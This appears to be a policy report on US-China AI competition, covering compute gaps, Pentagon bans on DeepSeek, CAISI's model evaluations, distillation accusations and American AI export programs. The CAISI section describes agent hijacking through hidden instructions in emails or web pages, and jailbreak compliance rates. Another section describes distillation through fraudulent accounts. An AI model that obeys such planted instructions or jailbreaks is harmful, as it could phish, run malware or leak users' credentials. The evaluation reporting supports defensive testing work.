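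China's position no longer depends on DeepSeek alone. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers, compared with three American leaders. But some of the Chinese developers' ability comes from American sources, including smuggled chips and distillation. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distillation in February 2026. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that it is more useful to ask how much of China's progress would continue if American companies slowed down.

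Some evidence on that may come soon. Parekh (2026), a commentator, writes in *AI* that Washington and the American laboratories moved against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation all at once in November 2026. Parekh expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to nine months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as a possible lag. Both figures are best read as forecasts, because measures taken in November can hardly have affected models already on the market.

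### Computing power

The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap in models. In November 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compared Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, with the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger had about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the site's computing power, starting from satellite photographs. The number and size of the cooling units on a building indicate how much heat it can shed, and so how much power its computers can draw. The paper then uses estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C does roughly 0.76 times the work of an Nvidia H100, a common yardstick, so the site was equivalent to about 81,000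 H100s. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. The paper projects growth to 141,000 by early 2028.

Cottier and Bye think two other sites in China may match or slightly exceed Horinger. Chinese companies also remotely use computing capacity abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this foreign capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, about twelve times Horinger's capacity, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

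## US government action against Chinese AI models

By late 2026, American law barred DeepSeek from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies but still allowed private users and most companies to use Chinese models. The Trump administration threatened sanctions and considered blacklisting more Chinese developers, but it relied mostly on warnings, published test results and the defences that American AI companies built themselves.

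### Four different concerns

American officials have four concerns about Chinese models, which they often raise together, although a measure that addresses one may do nothing about the others.

The most familiar concern is that user data could reach the Chinese state. Questions typed into DeepSeek's app go to a company subject to Chinese law. But this risk depends on who runs the model rather than who built it. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article by a former State Department official who wants tougher measures, acknowledges that no data flows to China when an American company runs the downloaded weights on its own machines.

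Censorship and propaganda are harder to avoid, because they are in the model's weights. According to the same article, a Chinese model running on American hardware still produces Chinese government talking points, such as denials of the Tiananmen Square massacre.

Weak security means outsiders can misuse a model too easily. An attacker might trick it into leaking its user's passwords, or a criminal might get it to write malware.

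Complaints about distillation mainly concern how a developer made its model. Removing DeepSeek from a government laptop may protect the data on it, but does not help an American company whose model DeepSeek has copied.

### Bans on government devices and contracts

The earliest bans came from agency heads and governors, who control their staff's equipment and did not need a new law. In the weeks after R1's release, the Navy and NASA restricted staff use of DeepSeek, and Texas, New York and Virginia barred it from state devices.

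Congress went further in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, enacted in December 2025. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, in AGORA's text, gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems, and gave contractors the same time to stop using it in their Pentagon work. The ban also covers AI from High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, and from companies that High-Flyer funds or owns at least 20% of. The defence secretary can grant waivers for research, testing, counterterrorism and critical missions. Section 6604 directs the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, Legis1 reports.

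The FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act only required the secretary to *consider* excluding AI from other companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Contractors have to stop using it only if he issues such guidance, so the act did not automatically ban models from Alibaba or Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes Kimi. Some summaries make the Pentagon ban sound much broader. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, a guide from the law firm Freshfields, describes it as covering AI from any company based in those four countries, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* does much the same.

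Two proposals would close that gap. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which would require the Pentagon to ban models from ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai. The ban would also cover models substantially derived from theirs, so a contractor could not avoid it by retraining and renaming a Chinese model. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the version of the bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved with the one the full House had passed by mid-October.

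The other proposal is the China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October 2026. It would apply to every federal agency and to any software built on a covered model. An American company whose accounting program ran on Kimi could lose its federal customers. Neither proposal had become law when Zhou wrote in mid-October.

### The Select Committee's case against DeepSeek

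The House Select Committee on China can demand documents and publish its findings, but it cannot ban anything. Its report of 16 April 2025, "DeepSeek Unmasked", set out most of the charges that officials still make. The committee presented the report as bipartisan and accused DeepSeek of covertly sending Americans' data to the Chinese Communist Party and shaping its answers to suit party propaganda (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025). It also accused the company of stealing from American AI developers and using Nvidia chips that it should not have had. *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025) reports that the committee demanded answers from Nvidia and opened an investigation into the chipmaker.

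DeepSeek disclosed in its privacy policy that it stored user data in China. The committee alleged more specifically that the data travelled through infrastructure linked to a company that the US government had designated as a Chinese military company.

In a January 2026 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the House Select Committee on China (2026) also alleged military use of DeepSeek, citing Chinese procurement records examined by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. The committee acknowledged that there was no public indication that DeepSeek was a military contractor when Nvidia gave it technical support.

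### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, after the administration's AI Action Plan directed it to examine Chinese models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 tests, including public ones and others it built privately with universities and federal agencies. Thirteen of the tests measured performance.

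The best American model beat DeepSeek's strongest model, V3.1, on almost every test. The table gives eight sets of scores, as percentages of tasks solved, from CAISI's later evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (CVE-Bench) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybersecurity (Cybench) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
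| Software repair (SWE-Bench Verified) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| Knowledge in many languages (MMMLU) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| School mathematics (SMT 2025) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| School mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

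CAISI found that an American model could match V3.1's performance at 35% lower cost on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the model as GPT-5-mini. CAISI compared the total cost of completing the tasks, which can differ substantially from the advertised price per token.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or web page. In CAISI's tests, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' login details, all in a simulated environment.

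Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model complies when it would otherwise refuse. R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The rates were not very high, at least for V3.1, which repeated such narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

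Lutnick used the evaluation to announce that "American AI dominates", but most of the best American models were closed, while DeepSeek's were free to download. DeepSeek's V3.1 did better than gpt-oss, the American open-weight model in the group, on six of the eight tests in the table. The choice of American model for the comparison therefore matters a great deal, particularly to a company that wants to run a model on its own servers.

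Another objection is that CAISI's 2026 security tests did not compare models under the same safeguards. The owner of a closed model can surround it with filters that block dangerous requests. CAISI left these filters on for the American closed models but ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers. This fairly tests what users of each would get, but it does not isolate the quality of the model itself. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) acknowledges that tests through the Chinese developers' own services might give different results, especially on security.

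The results also came late. The former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the Commerce Department then held the findings for months because its leaders could not decide what to do.

None of this accounts for a gap as large as 94% to 8%. CAISI's 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro included some results in DeepSeek's favour, which somewhat reduces the suspicion of bias.

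### Later evaluations of Chinese models

Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI evaluated in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the party talking points that CAISI tested in Chinese, and 7% in English. Few people were using it, and a month after release it had a tenth as many downloads as R1 had at the same stage. The article in Just Security claims that CAISI has found each new Chinese model to be more closely aligned with the party, in English as well as Mandarin. The K2 Thinking results are hard to reconcile with that claim, since the model was about as censored as R1-0528 in Chinese and CAISI called it relatively uncensored in English.

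By July 2026 the security results were more mixed. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and it withstood CAISI's custom attacks better than other open-weight models did, though not as well as closed American models. It also refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build a working attack on a software flaw without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

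Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. A week later CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They told the model to attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies only to small and poorly protected systems.

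In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of its target. The best American models did so for about 20. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

The American models were clearly better at hacking, but CAISI and its British partner had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their capabilities. Customers normally get these models with the safeguards on, while users who download an open-weight model can remove its refusals themselves.

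### The distillation dispute

In February 2026 OpenAI told the Select Committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, using new methods to hide its attempts, according to Defense One (2026). Anthropic made the most detailed accusation later that month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), saying that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude.

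| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it sought to copy |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers to make them harder to spot.

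DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, but some of its requests were well chosen. It asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind finished answers, which would give it examples for training a reasoning model. It also had Claude grade answers against a rubric. A good grader would let DeepSeek extend R1's training method to questions that no program can grade.

Anthropic said it had identified each laboratory with high confidence from IP addresses, account data and other technical traces. Its account is specific, but Anthropic is the injured party, a competitor and a supporter of export controls. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) favours sanctions but acknowledges that public evidence does not show how much any Chinese laboratory depends on distillation.

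On 23 April Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, signed a memorandum accusing entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation. The memorandum did not name any companies or impose any bans. It committed the government to share information with American developers, help them work out defences and explore ways to hold those responsible accountable. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It also reportedly raised the issue with Beijing in a formal message, weeks before Trump's visit there in May.

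A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described the memorandum as part of a new round of technology controls "in the name of distillation" and attributed it to American unease about Chinese AI, especially open-weight models. That unease may well be the motive, but this does not show that the accusation is false.

After Kimi K3 came out, Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build it and had used restricted chips, some of them in Thailand. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, as SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported.

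The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a House bill that the Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 22 April, would set out a formal procedure for such threats. The bill would require the government to identify the companies responsible within 180 days, publish their names and decide whether to put them on a trade blacklist. The president could also freeze their property but would not have to, so he could bargain over it in talks with Beijing.

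American companies moved faster. In October Anthropic introduced defences that, by its own account, cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90–99%. One stops users from editing a conversation's history. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, and admitted that the measures cost it revenue and could disrupt legitimate customers. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suggested that such defences could reduce the need for government intervention, according to Zhou.

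There is some evidence that safeguards against distillation worked. In late November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5, partly because these safeguards had improved. The claim comes from one anonymous person, and Z.ai did not immediately comment. If it is true, distillation mattered even to a laboratory that Anthropic had not named in February.

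### Trade blacklists and what remains legal

The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts American exports to the companies on it. Z.ai is already listed under its former name, Zhipu. In 2025 the department considered adding several more Chinese AI laboratories, according to an Axios report cited in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Zhou found that the department had listed none over distillation by October 2026.

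A listing makes it harder for a company to buy American chips, but it does not stop Americans from using what the company gives away. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* suggests that a listing would effectively cut Americans off from a laboratory's technology, but Z.ai's case suggests otherwise. Two popular American coding tools, Cursor and Windsurf, have built in its models, and CAISI itself downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website.

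Commerce has a more direct power over foreign information technology. It used this power in 2024 to ban the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. The former State Department official argues that the department could also use it to stop American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending data to Chinese services. He opposes a general ban because nobody can recall weights already downloaded, and because a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies.

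In October 2026, private individuals and most companies could still legally download, alter and use Chinese models. The main exceptions were government staff covered by device bans and contractors using DeepSeek for Pentagon work. Developers also set some conditions. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires a company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

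Many Americans were taking advantage of this freedom. In July, Chinese models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of AI systems, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

American officials have come to worry about dependence as well as spying. On 20 November two House committees published a joint report that compares Chinese AI to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American telephone companies bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later paid to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that Chinese models are already in wide use across the economy, that much of this use is hard to track, and that the United States has no open-weight alternative at a competitive price and performance. Its first recommendation is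 to build one. In the title of its accompanying statement, the House Select Committee on China (*Joint Investigation Report*, 2026) accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted".

The same day, Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The article does not identify any particular model or attack. The tests of Kimi K3 make his claim about cyberattacks plausible for weakly protected networks, but they were run in a simulation and are not evidence that anyone had used the model in a real attack.

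## The AI Action Plan and the export of American AI

The two House committees were worried about Americans using Chinese AI, but Washington has much less control over what other countries use. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed selling American chips, models and software to friendly countries so they would not come to rely on China's. By late November 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 33 groups of companies to offer complete American AI systems abroad, though none seems to have announced a sale through the program. The biggest chip approvals came in separate government deals with Gulf states.

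### Three pillars

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), with the words "Winning the Race" on its cover. It makes recommendations to federal agencies but has no money or legal force of its own. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was national security adviser as well as secretary of state, signed the introduction. They wrote that the United States must win a race for global dominance in AI just as it won the space race, and that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and benefit economically and militarily. The comparison is odd because winning the AI race, as the plan describes it, involves gaining foreign customers, which reaching the Moon did not require.

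The plan's first pillar, innovation, covers less regulation, support for open-weight models, and wider use of AI by companies, agencies and the armed forces. The infrastructure pillar covers faster permits for data centers and chip factories, and a larger electricity supply. According to the plan, American generating capacity has stagnated since the 1970s, while China has rapidly built out its grid. The last pillar, international diplomacy and security, contains most of the material on China.

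This last pillar broke with Biden's policy. Biden's administration relied heavily on controlling exports of advanced chips, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. In January 2025 it proposed the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of rules on access to computing power around the world, which provoked a backlash from allies. Trump's Commerce Department never enforced the rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but formally repealed it only in November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). CNAS sees the plan as a turn from restricting American technology to promoting it, which is true for allies and partners, but the plan recommended tighter restrictions for China.

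### Recommendations aimed at China

The plan seldom names China and usually refers to "adversaries" or "countries of concern". Its main proposal for competing abroad is to export the full range of American AI technology, from chips to applications, to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". The White House did not define membership, but another part of the plan suggests what members would have to do. It says allies should adopt American export controls and should not "backfill", which means selling China what American companies may not. If they backfill, the plan recommends pressuring them with the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to foreign goods that depend on American technology, and with secondary tariffs, which penalize one country for its dealings with another.

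The plan also recommends countering Chinese influence in international bodies, and lists the United Nations, the G7, the G20 and the International Telecommunication Union among those that have proposed AI rules or strategies. Its one specific complaint about China is that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Its other complaints, about burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, could apply equally to American allies. The plan calls for American diplomats to argue for rules that promote innovation and reflect American values. A year earlier, the United States had backed a Chinese UN resolution on AI. Within a week of the plan's release, China was promoting a rival plan for global AI governance.

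The plan's stated aim on chips is to deny adversaries access to advanced computing power. The Commerce Department would work with intelligence officials to find out where chips are being diverted, and would check more often on buyers in high-risk countries. Agencies would also explore location verification, a way of checking which country a chip is in. One method is to time the chip's reply to a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The plan also identifies a gap in the controls on chipmaking equipment. The United States and its allies restrict sales of the major machines but not of many of their components, which a Chinese manufacturer could use to build or repair its own machines.

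The plan also directed CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Another recommendation covers backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger, and assessments of how widely foreign AI systems are used. CAISI's figures on downloads of Chinese models are a modest start on measuring that use.

### Biological weapons, cyberattacks and talks

The plan warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. It says that because American developers are ahead, the risks in their models are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. The plan therefore calls for CAISI to work with developers to test leading models for these risks.

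To guard against biological weapons, the plan proposes screening DNA orders as well as testing AI models. Someone who got a recipe for a dangerous virus from a chatbot would still need the genetic material, and companies sell DNA made to order. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and it calls for enforcement instead of voluntary promises. It also proposes that suppliers share data on suspicious customers, which could expose someone who splits an order among several companies. The Department of Homeland Security would lead a new center where operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure could share warnings about cyberattacks.

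The plan does not mention talks with China, the Geneva meeting or the Lima statement, and it does not propose a new channel. This leaves a gap in its biosecurity policy, which relies on allies and partners to adopt similar screening. A customer whom American suppliers turn away could still try a supplier in China. The section on AI incidents is also limited to domestic measures. It covers how federal agencies should prepare for the failure of an AI system, but not how to warn another government about a failure or receive such a warning. The administration did not take up that problem with Beijing until 2026.

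### The argument for exporting AI

The AI Action Plan argues that many countries want AI but cannot build all of it themselves, and that they will turn to America's rivals if they cannot buy it from the United States. It calls letting that happen "an unforced error". Suppose a health ministry puts its records on an American cloud service that runs on Nvidia chips. Its engineers learn the American tools, its contractors write software for them, and replacing the system becomes more expensive every year. If the ministry had started with Huawei chips and a Chinese model, the same difficulty of switching would favour China.

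By exporting AI, the United States would gain revenue, influence over technical standards and the ability to threaten to cut off supplies. The executive order that set up the export program explicitly makes it U.S. policy to reduce international dependence on adversaries' AI. William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that continued American leadership depends on exporting AI to allies.

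The argument's weak point is its assumption that China can supply whatever the United States withholds, which is doubtful for chips. Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's, and Chinese companies want those chips themselves. ServerNews reports that Huawei nevertheless offered its AI chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) while American concerns about China were still holding up Nvidia's sales there. A Gulf state that Washington refused might well have bought some Huawei chips, but it would probably have ended up with much less computing power.

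The assumption is much stronger for models, because anyone can download a good Chinese one. Chips are therefore Washington's best bargaining tool, but it faces the stiffest Chinese competition in models.

### From executive order to sale

Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on the day the plan came out. The text, the Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export program and told it to invite proposals from consortia, meaning groups of companies that sell together. Each consortium has to offer a full-stack export package with five layers:

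- chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security for those models
- applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

The Commerce Department opened the call for proposals on 1 April 2026, more than eight months after the order. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires an American company to lead each consortium. At least 51% of the value of the hardware should come from manufacturing in the United States, which is a demanding standard because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of Nvidia's chips. The 51% threshold is only a presumption, so the department can approve a package that falls short.

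Chinese companies cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners in a consortium. The call does not ban hardware from Chinese suppliers outright, but a consortium has to disclose it. The call bans open-weight models from Chinese developers, but that clause does not mention models derived from them, so an American company's retrained version of a Chinese model might be allowed. The Senate's proposed ban for the Pentagon would cover derived models.

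The call also allows for countries that want their own AI industry. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can provide the models or most of the hardware in a package for its home country. A government could then buy American chips and still run a domestic model, which may be easier to accept than complete dependence on American suppliers.

Applications closed on 30 June, and the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 in total. Commerce consulted the State, Energy and War Departments and Trump's science office. Commerce did not rank the proposals, and had promised to approve any it judged to be in the national interest. It named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, about two months later than its timetable implied. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft,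 IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) counts only 19 lead companies, because several lead more than one consortium.

An approved package goes on a "menu" that American commercial diplomats show to foreign buyers. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one package, from the software company Salesforce. It runs on Salesforce's cloud system, manages data with Informatica's tools, and offers AI agents built on models from Salesforce or other companies. A foreign tax office that chose this package would still have to negotiate a contract with the consortium. If the project needed new chips and exporting them to that country required a licence, the consortium would apply for one and could expect a faster review.

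The consortium could also ask for federal money from existing agencies, as the order creates no new fund. The Export-Import Bank can lend or guarantee loans, the International Development Finance Corporation can invest in a project or insure it against political risks such as war and expropriation, and the Trade and Development Agency can pay for feasibility studies. The secretary of state chairs the group that coordinates this support, but each agency applies its own lending standards, and Commerce does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a customer.

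The 33 approvals were therefore not sales. On 30 November, Commerce opened a further route, for consortia that already have a specific foreign deal in mind and need to supply only the layers it requires. This is more practical, since few buyers want to replace everything at once, but it weakens the idea of selling a complete American system.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argued before the selection that the administration should treat the program as economic statecraft rather than a way to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The list of winners partly supports this worry. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, and Microsoft and IBM are already well known abroad. The call for proposals partly addresses the problem. Applicants must identify their foreign competitors, and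 they have a stronger case in markets where American help could sway a buyer's choice between American and Chinese technology. But the department can approve a package for any foreign market, so the results will depend on where officials focus their effort.

### The UAE campus and other Gulf deals

The best-known Gulf deal predates the program. On 15 May 2025, Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The plan was for 5 gigawatts of data centers, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors, on a 26-square-kilometre site. It would be the largest such campus outside the United States.

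The builder is G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. Its American partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, and SoftBank of Japan is also involved.

The UAE accepted security conditions, promising strict measures to stop chips from going elsewhere and agreeing to work with Washington on "know your customer" checks, which require a data center's operator to find out who is really using its computers. The announcement reserved the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate data centers in the United States in return for American technology, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center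 plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). This is the clearest case of a wealthy country choosing American AI over Chinese AI in exchange for chips, which was the Action Plan's aim.

Approvals to ship the chips were slow at first, then sped up. ServerNews describes the approvals for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, drawing on the Wall Street Journal and Datacenter Dynamics. The Qatari figure comes from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

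| Date | Country | What Washington agreed to allow |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | UAE and Saudi Arabia | 35,000 Nvidia GB300s or their equivalent for each country |
| July 2026 | UAE | G42 can buy freely for at least nine months |
| November 2026 | Qatar | up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 |

The July decision put the UAE on a par with European countries, South Korea and India for buying American technology. Microsoft and OpenAI no longer had to wait months for licences to equip data centers there. The UAE had helped the American military campaign in the Middle East, so rewarding an ally was probably part of the motive. The Journal also pointed to possible conflicts of interest. Trump had reported $263 million in income from selling part of his stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company. Investors from the UAE and elsewhere in the region had said they would put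 $500 million into the company. This makes it harder to treat the approval as purely a judgement about China, though it does not show that the investment influenced the decision.

In September, Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts were still due to start operating by the end of the year, and EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* gave the same schedule in late October. The rest of the campus may differ considerably from the original design. In March, during the war that began in February, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran's armed forces then released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' sources expect the UAE to spread the later phases across the country, possibly with some buildings underground and with air defenses. G42 said work was progressing as planned. The Action Plan presents exports as a way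 of extending American power, but a data center near a Gulf air base that hosts American troops also adds to what must be defended.

Qatar's deal allows its national AI company, QAI, to buy up to 100,000 chips, and American-operated data centers in Qatar to have up to 200,000. The conditions cover physical access, remote access and customer checks, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau is to monitor compliance. If each chip is at least as powerful as an Nvidia H100, which is likely, the full allocation would have nearly four times the estimated computing power of Huawei's Horinger site. These figures are ceilings, and the first deliveries to the UAE show how long it can take to turn an approval into a working data center.

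The Commerce Department's announcement of the Qatari deal emphasizes tens of billions of dollars in chip exports and links the deal to a $1.2 trillion economic partnership that Trump and Qatar agreed to in May 2025. It does not mention China. In the Gulf at least, the administration appears to care about money as much as about keeping Chinese AI out.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led group of partners in the AI supply chain. Its name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the raw material of silicon chips. The group focuses on suppliers, unlike the export program, which is aimed at customers.

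The United States needs these partners because it can't make advanced AI hardware alone. A typical AI chip depends on a Dutch machine to print its circuits, a Taiwanese factory to manufacture it and, often, South Korean memory. China dominates the refining of rare earths and restricted their export during the tariff conflict of 2025. A group of friendly suppliers could make the United States less vulnerable to such restrictions. It could also make the chip controls more effective, since an American ban achieves little if a company in another country sells China a substitute. The Action Plan had recommended coordinating such controls among smaller groups of countries so that Washington would not have to rely only on treaty bodies.

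In August 2026 the State Department launched a program under Pax Silica to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Faster trade helps when the problem is paperwork or delay, but replacing a mineral that only China refines in large quantities would take new mines and refineries.

### How exports compete with Chinese AI

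A country that buys American chips can still run Chinese software on them, such as DeepSeek's models on Nvidia processors. A government could also use an American model in its finance ministry and a Chinese one in its schools. The export program can't prevent this, because a buyer may take only some layers of a package.

Defenders of the program can point to the UAE, which gave up its AI ties with China to get American chips. But few other countries want as many chips or have as much money to invest in America, so Washington has less to offer them and can ask for less in return. A country that buys from both American and Chinese suppliers still depends less on China than one that buys everything from Huawei. That is a tolerable outcome if the goal is to prevent dependence on China, but a partial failure if the goal is American "dominance", as the plan puts it.

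Competition from cheap open-weight models is harder to counter. DeepSeek downloads surged in 2025, and Chinese models were popular on OpenRouter in 2026. Both show strong demand for Chinese models among people who are free to choose, and who needed no trade mission or government loan to adopt them. Neither is a good measure of what foreign governments use, because people can download a model and never run it, and OpenRouter's customers are developers who can switch models easily.

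One reply is that a hospital using free weights still needs someone to host the model, connect it to patient records, secure it and fix it when it fails, and a consortium can sell all of that. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's V4 Pro also showed that the price difference is smaller than it looks. These are good arguments for large, well-funded institutions, but they are weaker for a start-up in Nairobi or Jakarta with two capable engineers, who can rent a server and install a Chinese model the same afternoon.

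The program has some room to compete on open-weight models because a consortium can include a foreign one, provided that it comes from outside the countries of concern and an American-controlled company deploys and supports it. But the House committees concluded in November 2026 that the United States had no open-weight model that could match the Chinese ones on price and performance. Until it does, exports are likely to spread American chips and cloud services more successfully than American models.

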